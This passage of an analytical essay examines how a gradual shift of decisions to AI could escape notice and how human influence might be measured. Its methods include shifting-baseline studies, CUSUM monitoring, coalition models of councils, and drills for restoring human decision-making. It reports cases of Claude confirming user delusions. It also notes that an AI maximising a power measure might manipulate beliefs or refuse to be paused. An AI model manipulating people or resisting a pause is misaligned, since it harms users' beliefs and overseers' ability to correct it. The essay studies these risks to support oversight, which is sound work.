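The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a human version of the problem in a 1995 article, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. Each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later declines against them. The stocks had shrunk by the time the next generation started work, so that generation used a lower baseline. Each generation could therefore report a modest decline while nobody reported the total. Pauly later wrote in The Solutions Journal that every generation judges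 "the state of the world and society around it" in this way.

According to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73% of the older beach-seine fishers at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil recognised that people had overfished a local shark, while beginners mistakenly believed that it was naturally rare there. The community now depends partly on species that earlier fishers ignored or used as bait.

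Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries that compared people of different ages or levels of experience. The studies contained 77 measures of how people perceived their environment, of which 64 gave a clear result. On 55 of these (86%), older people had the higher baseline, meaning they remembered a richer environment or perceived more decline. The pattern was more consistent for fish and other natural resources (22 of 23) than for climate (24 of 31). Some gaps were large, as in an Italian study where the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest.

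The count treats small and large studies alike and ignores whether each result was statistically significant. All the studies questioned people of different ages at a single time instead of following the same people for decades. Older people may remember the past as better than it was, though Soga and Gaston doubt that this explains much, because the environment was deteriorating in almost all of the places studied. A more basic problem is that someone who has fished for five years has seen less decline than someone who has fished for forty, so the younger person may report less change and be right about the years they have fished. The Brazilian beginners are better evidence because they mistook a depleted species for a naturally rare one.

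In the 101-stage series, the same mistake would be to think that people never did the things they no longer do. A child born at stage 40 might learn that machines set interest rates but never learn that committees of people once did.

### A reference point that moves in about five years

People can also lose track of a change within their own lifetimes. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million people posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the tweets about weather in each county and week, assuming that people comment more on weather they find unusual. In effect, they compared places with the same current temperatures but different temperatures in recent years.

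In the colder parts of the year, people at first commented more on the weather when a week was 3°C below the local average for 1981–1990. Where such cold had returned for more than five years in a row, this increase disappeared. Unusual heat in humid weather stopped being remarkable even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most.

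People might have stopped commenting on the cold because they had adapted, for example by buying warmer coats, and it no longer mattered to them. To check this, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these tweets gloomier, and the effect was still there after five to ten years, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures.

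Moore and colleagues then applied the moving reference point to 40 simulations of the US climate up to 2100 under a high-emissions scenario. Temperatures rose far above those of 1981–2010, but were only slightly higher than people would by then expect. In 26% of years they were lower than expected, so those years would seem cool despite the severe warming.

If something changes at a steady rate, people who compare the present with a fixed number of years ago always see the same difference, which is the rate times that number of years. The quantities in the 101-stage series rise by a tenth of a percentage point a year, so someone who compares the present with five years ago would see a difference of half a point at both stage 5 and stage 95.

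Tweets show what people mention, which may differ from what they notice. Someone may notice a fifth strange winter and see no point in posting about it. Politically, though, staying silent may do as much harm as not noticing, since governments tend to act on problems that have public attention. The results also cover only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues suspect that storms, floods and wildfires are harder to get used to.

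### Categories that stretch

The meaning of a category can shift, as can the baseline. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students up to 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants, that share then fell in steps to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

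| Study | Participants | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots became rarer | More of the in-between dots counted as blue |
| 2 | 39 | They warned people that blue dots would become rarer | Same as study 1 |
| 3 | 91 | They told some people to stay consistent, and offered some of those a chance of $10 | Same, but weaker with the money |
| 4 | 37 | Blue dots became rare suddenly for some people | Same, whether sudden or gradual |
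| 5 | 22 | Blue dots became more common | Fewer of the in-between dots counted as blue |
| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces became rarer | More of the faces counted as threats |
| 7 | 84 | Unethical research proposals became rarer | People rejected more of the ambiguous proposals |

This shift comes from the mix of cases a person has recently seen, whereas the one contextualists describe comes from comparing two neighbouring cases.

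Such a shift could hide the loss of human influence or expose it, depending on which category becomes rare. As decisions made by people become rarer, for example, people might stretch that category to include a minister who signs whatever the machine recommends. At stage 80, humans take part in 20% of consequential decisions. If people also sign off on half of the rest without examining them, and everyone has come to count a signature as taking part, the human share will appear to be 60%.

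If strict rules made serious cases of "machines overstepping their role" rare, people might start objecting to trivial ones, and so become more alert to small losses. But in the 101-stage series, serious cases become more common. Study 5 suggests that people would then stop objecting to things that would once have shocked them, so they would be least watchful when the rules were failing.

The effect may not extend to every kind of judgment. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other items, mostly finds the opposite. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them and become less willing to call a doubtful item a target. Checking thousands of machine decisions for the occasional serious error is more like searching than sorting dots, so a person doing it might miss a larger share of the errors as they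 became rarer.

### Making a slow trend look sudden

Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, used to freeze often enough for people to skate and play hockey on it. Grace Liu, then a Princeton student, learned from old newspapers and long-term residents that skating there had declined sharply over the past century, and that people missed it. Few of them would have noticed a small rise in the average winter temperature.

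Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested whether yes-or-no records have this effect in general, in experiments with 799 people. In the main experiment, which they describe in *Informing the Boiling Frog*, each participant saw a chart of either a fictional town's winter temperatures or whether its lake had frozen each year. The trends in the two datasets were equally strong. People who saw the lake chart thought that climate change had affected the town more. They even thought that the temperature had changed more, although their chart didn't show temperature. The difference in perceived impact was 0.40 standard deviations, which means that a random viewer of the lake chart would rate the impact higher than a random viewer of the temperature chart roughly 61% of the time.

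In follow-up experiments with 398 people, viewers of yes-or-no data were more likely to see a sudden shift, and they agreed more closely on when it had happened. Liu and colleagues call this shift an illusion because the underlying trend was gradual. The illusion is useful in one way, since people who agree on a date can more easily act together. But it could also mislead them into looking for a special event that year or thinking everything was fine before then.

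The three quantities in the 101-stage series rise evenly, with no yes-or-no event like a lake freezing. People could invent a yes-or-no question, such as "Did humans take part in at least half of this year's important decisions?" The answer would be yes for 500 years and no from then on, but the date of the switch would depend entirely on the choice of one half as the threshold. Whether a lake froze, by contrast, already mattered to people who wanted to skate on it before anyone charted the data.

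Natural yes-or-no events are easier to find at a smaller scale. The share of judges who are human may fall smoothly across a country, but any particular town either has a human judge or doesn't. Records of such events would work well for tracking substitution, where somebody loses a position on a definite day. Delegation produces fewer such events, because a minister may read a little less of each report every year without there being a clear point at which the minister stops really reading them.

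### From weather to AI

Moore, Levari, Liu and their colleagues didn't study how people get used to AI, and neither did the researchers whose work Soga and Gaston reviewed. One obvious difference between AI and the changes they studied is speed.

| Time the whole change takes | Difference from 5 years ago | Difference from 30 years ago |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.5 points | 3 points |
| 100 years | 5 points | 30 points |
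| 20 years | 25 points | up to 100 points |

A change that takes a thousand years is almost invisible to the people living through it, while a 20-year change is hard to miss even for someone who remembers only the last five years. The delegation of research at Anthropic has happened even faster. After such fast changes, most of the people who lived before them are still alive to remember what came before, so generational forgetting is a greater danger for slow enhancement than for a quick handover of jobs and decisions.

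Rapid change avoids only part of the problem. In Levari and colleagues' fourth study, people widened the category "blue" just as much when blue dots suddenly became rare as when they did so gradually. If people get used to AI as quickly as they get used to odd weather, they might be alarmed by a new kind of delegation when it arrives and take it for granted five years later. The period in which people might object would then be short, even though everyone had noticed the change.

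AI also differs from bad weather in that people often like it. The cold kept lowering people's moods after they had stopped talking about it, so some sign of harm remained. Someone who hands tedious decisions to a machine may just feel relieved. Soga and Gaston note that baselines can in theory also rise when conditions improve, although only nine of their 77 measures pointed that way and most of those results weren't statistically significant. If this happens with AI, people who grew up with instant medical advice would regard a week's wait for a doctor as a hardship. They could then forget which decisions humans used to make, but still be well aware of what they would lose by making them again.

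None of this research touches enhancement, where the observers themselves change.

People can know about a change without perceiving it. Most people learned about global warming from scientists, who had records, rather than from paying attention to the weather. Soga and Gaston recommend teaching people what the environment used to be like, but warn that information often has a limited and short-lived effect. They think the most direct remedy is to restore some natural places so that people can experience them. The equivalent for human influence might be to keep some courts, schools or town councils where people still make the decisions. These might be slower and more expensive than automated ones, but people born at stage 40 could visit one and see how it worked.

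## Measuring a slow loss of human control

People can find out whether human influence is shrinking without knowing where humanity ends. To detect a trend, they need a fixed baseline, an early measurement that nobody later adjusts. To decide when to act, they also need a threshold. A doctor can tell that a patient is losing weight by comparing each reading with the first, but needs some idea of what weight is dangerous to know when to send the patient to hospital.

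### Detecting a slow decline

Suppose a statistics office publishes a yearly index of human influence. The true value starts at 100 and falls by 1 point a year. Each reading contains random error with a standard deviation of 3, so about two-thirds of readings land within 3 points of the true value.

Comparing each year with the previous one works badly. The expected drop is 1 point, but both readings contain errors, so the difference has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points (3 × √2). The index would appear to rise in about 41% of years, so anyone who wanted to deny the decline could usually point to a recent recovery.

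Factories use a better method to catch small faults on production lines. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up deviations from a fixed target. With the formula in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), the running total for a fall from 100 is:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + 100 − x(t) − k)

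Here x(t) is the reading in year *t*, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary noise, often half a standard deviation, here 1.5. Each year the office takes the shortfall from 100, subtracts 1.5 and adds the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, the office resets it to zero so that a run of good years can't hide a later decline. The alarm goes off when the total passes a chosen level, here 15.

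| Year | Expected index | Shortfall from 100 | Shortfall minus 1.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 98 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 97 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 96 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 95 | 5 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 6 | 94 | 6 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 93 | 7 | 5.5 | 18 |

On the expected path, the alarm goes off in year 7. Noise in the actual readings could bring it forward or delay it.

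The fixed baseline is essential. If the office reset it each year to the previous year's reading, the expected shortfall would always be 1 point. That is less than the allowance, so on the expected path the total would stay at zero however far the index fell. People whose own baselines shift can miss a gradual decline in much the same way.

Adding up the shortfalls also helps. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that a chart which judges each reading alone loses the information in earlier ones. Suppose influence fell by 3 points and stayed there. A rule that requires a single reading below 91, three standard deviations under the baseline, would take about 44 years on average to detect the drop. This cumulative sum would take about ten years on average, according to a table published by the software company SAS.

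The method would work even at the pace of the 101-stage series, where each quantity changes by a tenth of a point a year. With the same noise, the expected total passes 15 in year 32, after a loss of 3.2 points. Nobody would notice a change that small in daily life, but an office that kept its records could report it within the length of one career.

A lower alarm level gives an earlier warning but more false alarms from noise. The last column below uses SAS's figures for an index that isn't changing.

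| Alarm level | Alarm on the expected path | Average wait for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Year 5 | 39 years |
| 9 | Year 6 | 118 years |
| 12 | Year 6 | 335 years |
| 15 | Year 7 | 931 years |

Lowering the level from 15 to 6 gains two years but makes false alarms about 24 times as frequent. A government that believed a false alarm might take useful machines out of hospitals, and people who had lived through several might ignore a real one. Even at level 15, an office tracking 100 independent indicators should expect a false alarm about every nine years.

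These figures assume bell-shaped errors that are independent from year to year. Real errors might not be independent, since a flaw in one year's survey could easily carry over into the next. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) describes the usual remedy, removing the correlation between readings first, and finds that skewed data can also make the rate of false alarms differ from the expected rate.

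### From a trend to a decision

The alarm in year 7 shows that the index has fallen, but not whether 93 is dangerously low. Conservationists also struggle to turn monitoring into action. Some of their programmes monitored a species until it went extinct, without the data ever prompting anyone to intervene in time.

One remedy is to agree on a trigger in advance. *A road map for designing and implementing a biological monitoring program* describes threshold monitoring, in which a grassland manager might burn, graze or mow the land once shrubs and trees cover a specified share of it. The trigger doesn't have to match a natural boundary. *Identifying Thresholds for Ecosystem-Based Management* distinguishes ecological thresholds, where a small change in conditions produces a large response, from decision criteria, which people set to prompt action. In *Strategic Adaptive Management for Transparency,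 Accountability and Learning*, managers set "thresholds of potential concern" by pooling the judgement of researchers, staff and local people, and revise them as they learn more.

*A road map* recommends threshold monitoring where managers already know how the system will respond, as they know how fire affects shrubs. The comparison is weak here because nobody has ever returned a largely automated government to human control, so nobody knows how long it would take.

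The trigger for action has to allow for the time a response takes. Suppose that recovery becomes impossible somewhere between 70 and 50 on the index, and that passing laws and training people takes 25 years, during which the index keeps falling by 1 point a year. People would have to start at 95 to stop the fall at 70, or at 75 to stop it at 50. The cumulative sum gives its alarm at 93, two years too late to stop the fall at 70. So a society that wants to be safe may have to act on the first reliable sign of a decline, or even before it.

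All of this assumes an index that nobody has yet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that long-running studies or time-series methods might reveal disempowerment before its worst effects arrive, but only as the concept becomes clearer.

### Counting who can decide

The most precise proposal comes from Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research institute RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing among themselves. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

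In a nine-seat council that decides by majority, any five members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are 126 such coalitions. Suppose machines take over the seats one at a time.

| Seats held by machines | All-human majorities of five | Mixed | All-machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 56 | 70 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | 105 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 120 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 125 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 125 | 1 |
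| 6 | 0 | 120 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 126 |

After four seats have gone to machines, every majority still includes at least one human. After the fifth, machines that vote alike can decide everything by themselves. This boundary is sharp, and finding it doesn't require a definition of "human control".

The humans lose much of their power before that point, though. When machines hold four seats and always agree, they need only one of the five human votes to win, while the humans must all agree to outvote them. Humans can also keep some power after the boundary. If the five machines come from rival companies and often disagree, the four remaining humans may still cast the deciding votes.

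Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer humans take part. If the council shrinks from nine people to three, a minimal majority falls from five members to two.
- **AI enfranchisement:** machines gain decision-making power. If the nine humans keep their seats and the council adds machine members, the tenth machine gives the machines a majority of 19, although no human has lost a seat.
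- **AI agenda control:** machines influence which options reach the humans.

Replacing councillors with machines combines the first two. The minimal majority has five members throughout, so the change shows clearly in its composition but not in its size.

Agenda control can make the sharp boundary meaningless. Suppose all nine councillors are human, and a machine sorts through forty possible budgets and presents three. The councillors debate and vote freely, and all 126 possible five-member majorities are human, yet the machine has ruled out 37 budgets that nobody on the council has seen. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about the missing options. A separate group of people could draw up a list of budgets without the machine and compare it with the shortlist, but this would take time that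 the council was trying to save.

The model also has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux propose it as a fixed point for measuring how far the erosion still has to go. It is a poor warning sign because it comes so late. The council hasn't reached it even when machines hold all nine seats, as long as any five of them can form a majority. A human dictator would also fit the formal description, so who is in the last coalition matters as much as the fact that there is only one.

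Moon and Boudreaux advise policymakers to consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. On the nine-seat council, that could mean a limit of four machine seats, so that any majority includes at least one human. Most numerical limits on gradual change are partly arbitrary, but this requirement determines the exact number.

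The approach works best where there are seats and a voting rule. It would be hard to list the decisive coalitions behind a change in house prices or in what people find funny, and much of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues worry about is of this kind. Moon and Boudreaux, however, think their metrics apply to many kinds of decision processes.

### What people hand over in conversation

People also delegate decisions in private, where no council records them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or the University of Toronto. They defined people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs were inaccurate, their value judgements weren't really their own, or their actions went against their values.

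A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mainly measured the potential for these three distortions. One Claude model filtered out conversations where these were hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
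| Value judgement distortion | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1% of those on software.

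Some transcripts suggested that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't fit their values, such as sending an ex-partner a message Claude had drafted. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot.

Anthropic lets users rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average, but approval fell below average where users appeared to have already acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. Reality distortion was the exception, since users who had come to believe something false still rated the conversations highly. A satisfaction survey would therefore miss these users.

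Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those topics. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. As models improved, users also had fewer simple failures to complain about, which could have increased the share of other conversations in the sample. The rise is a reason to keep measuring, but it isn't strong evidence that people in general were losing their independence.

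The ratings are fairly rough. More than 95% of them came within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level in every case except the severe ones.

The study could still serve as the fixed baseline that a cumulative sum needs, because Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions. Anyone repeating it should use the same model as the rater, because a stricter rater's scores could be mistaken for a change in human behaviour. Re-rating the old conversations with the new model would also avoid this problem, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time.

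These conversations are only distantly connected to humanity's influence. Someone who lets Claude write a break-up message hasn't weakened anyone's control over the state. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link through work, where teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working alone. If the people on those teams mostly pass on the AI's judgements, then even with a person signing every document, more and more of the economy could run on values that no person chose.

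### Use is not the same as loss

The easiest thing to measure is how much people use AI. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and other parts of society. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research is a similar figure. The blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many such proposals don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, if everyone has AI write their code, they may just be getting more done.

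The objection is right. A composer with a piano can do far more than one with only a voice, even though the piano takes over the work of producing notes. Sharma and colleagues also point out that losing a skill does not necessarily disempower people. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS still gets where they want to go. A rise in AI use is therefore a reason to look more closely, but other evidence is needed to show whether people have lost anything.

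*A few quick thoughts* proposes several kinds of evidence, including whether people can still predict what a system will do. An artist who can carry out a particular vision has more control than one who types prompts and picks the best result. Researchers could also interview people about whether they feel in control, although their answers may be unreliable, as with the users who rated their own delusions highly.

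Boudreaux would track how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. The override rate is easy to collect but ambiguous, because two officials can have the same rate when only one of them is really checking. Suppose each reviews 1,000 recommendations and rejects 10, an override rate of 1%. The first official's machine made 10 errors, and the official caught them all. The second official's machine made 100 errors, and the official caught only 10.

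A direct test can tell the two officials apart. *A few quick thoughts* suggests sending reviewers cases they should reject and seeing whether they do. If each official receives 50 planted errors, the first should catch nearly all and the second about five. This is the best of the proposed signs for delegation because it measures what an outside observer can't see. A reader commented on the post that such tests mainly cover the errors their designers expect, and that overseers who spot a problem may keep quiet for fear of liability. Officials who know about the test may also pay more attention while it lasts.

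Researchers have also begun to define human power mathematically. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares what a person could have achieved at the start without an AI adviser with what they can expect to achieve as the relationship goes on, judging both by the person's *original* goals. If the first is 80 and the second is 60, the disempowerment is 20, even if the person now has different goals and feels satisfied. Keeping the goals fixed prevents contentment produced by the adviser from hiding a loss. But the measure would also record a loss when someone outgrows a foolish ambition, which is the same problem as judging every later generation by the values of stage 0.

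A good measure of human power can still be a bad goal for an AI system. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) examines a system that tries to increase a measure of total human power. Many of the resulting incentives seem desirable, but the system might also manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let people pause it. The measure leaves out people's ability to affect one another's power, which is a large part of politics.

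### The point of no return as a boundary

None of these indicators provides a natural place to draw a line. The point of no return is the most promising candidate, because warnings are useless after it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the case for it in his post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. Elsewhere he argues that a point of no return caused by AI will probably come before world economic growth accelerates, so people who wait for the growth figures to change could easily miss it.

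Focusing on the point of no return also avoids the dispute over what counts as human, because someone who wants humanity to become posthuman and someone who wants it to stay as it is both have a reason to keep the decision open. And it distinguishes situations that look the same from outside. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, permanent disempowerment requires both losing meaningful influence and having no realistic means of restoring it. They rate influence from 0 to 1 and treat the chance of recovery separately. Two countries could both score 0.3 for influence, but one that still trains judges and engineers has a far better chance of recovering it than one that has closed its law schools.

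The main objection is that the point at which people can no longer take back control may itself be vague. Whether they can reverse a process depends on the cost and time allowed. If taking back control would cost 2% of national income at stage 20 and one percentage point more at each later stage, no stage is obviously the one where it becomes impossible. In conservation, *Identifying ecological thresholds for regulating human activity* similarly objects that regulators rely on ecological thresholds although the concept has no clear and generally accepted definition.

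How vague the point is depends on how the difficulty of going back grows. In some cases it could jump. Suppose that machines take over a country's courts in a single year, and the last judges who decided cases alone retire 35 years later. Until then, they can teach others. Afterwards, people would have to rebuild the skill from books, and going back would become much harder within a decade or so. That boundary would be fairly sharp, and people could predict it from the judges' ages. Where the difficulty only rises gradually, the boundary would stay blurred. Planners can cope with some vagueness by acting before the earliest plausible date, as in the example with 70 and 50, but they may then give up useful machines sooner than they need to.

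A deeper difficulty is that the definition concerns what people could do *if they wanted to*. If people at stage 60 can take back their old positions and decisions but don't want to, they haven't passed the point of no return, and they may never pass it, even if the series runs to stage 99. Anyone who thinks such a world has lost something important needs an additional criterion. The point of no return is more useful for measuring involuntary disempowerment than slow changes in what people value.

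The point at which humans lose control is also hard to observe. If nobody challenges the AI systems that run a society, as in the scenarios Jedlička criticises, nobody finds out whether a challenge would have worked. The society could stay on either side of that point for decades without knowing which side it is on.

### Rehearsing a reversal

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and that they keep the expertise, institutional knowledge and structures for deliberation they would need to do so. An organisation could test its ability to work without AI by switching its AI systems off for a week each year, much as a hospital tests its backup generator.

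Suppose a city's planning office handles 1,000 applications a week with AI. In the first yearly drill without AI, the staff manage 600. If they manage 570 the next year and 540 the year after, the city has a yearly index of its capacity to reverse its reliance on AI, with the first drill as the fixed baseline. A cumulative sum can show whether the decline is more than noise. If 300 applications a week are too urgent to wait, that number is a natural threshold, and the office should act well before its staff's capacity falls that low.

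Each drill also helps preserve the capacity it measures, because the staff have to do the work themselves. But it slows service for a week every year, and competitors who skip the drill avoid that slowdown.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover lost agency: they may no longer have the skills, removing the machines could be costly and complicated, and AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back. A drill tests the first quite well. It gives some idea of the second, but only for one office at a time. A planning office can borrow staff from the next city during its own drill, but not if every city switches off its machines in the same week. A scheduled drill can't test the third, because the machines stop when someone tells them to. Failing a drill therefore shows that an office can't take over quickly, but passing shows only that its staff could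 do the work if the AI systems gave up control.
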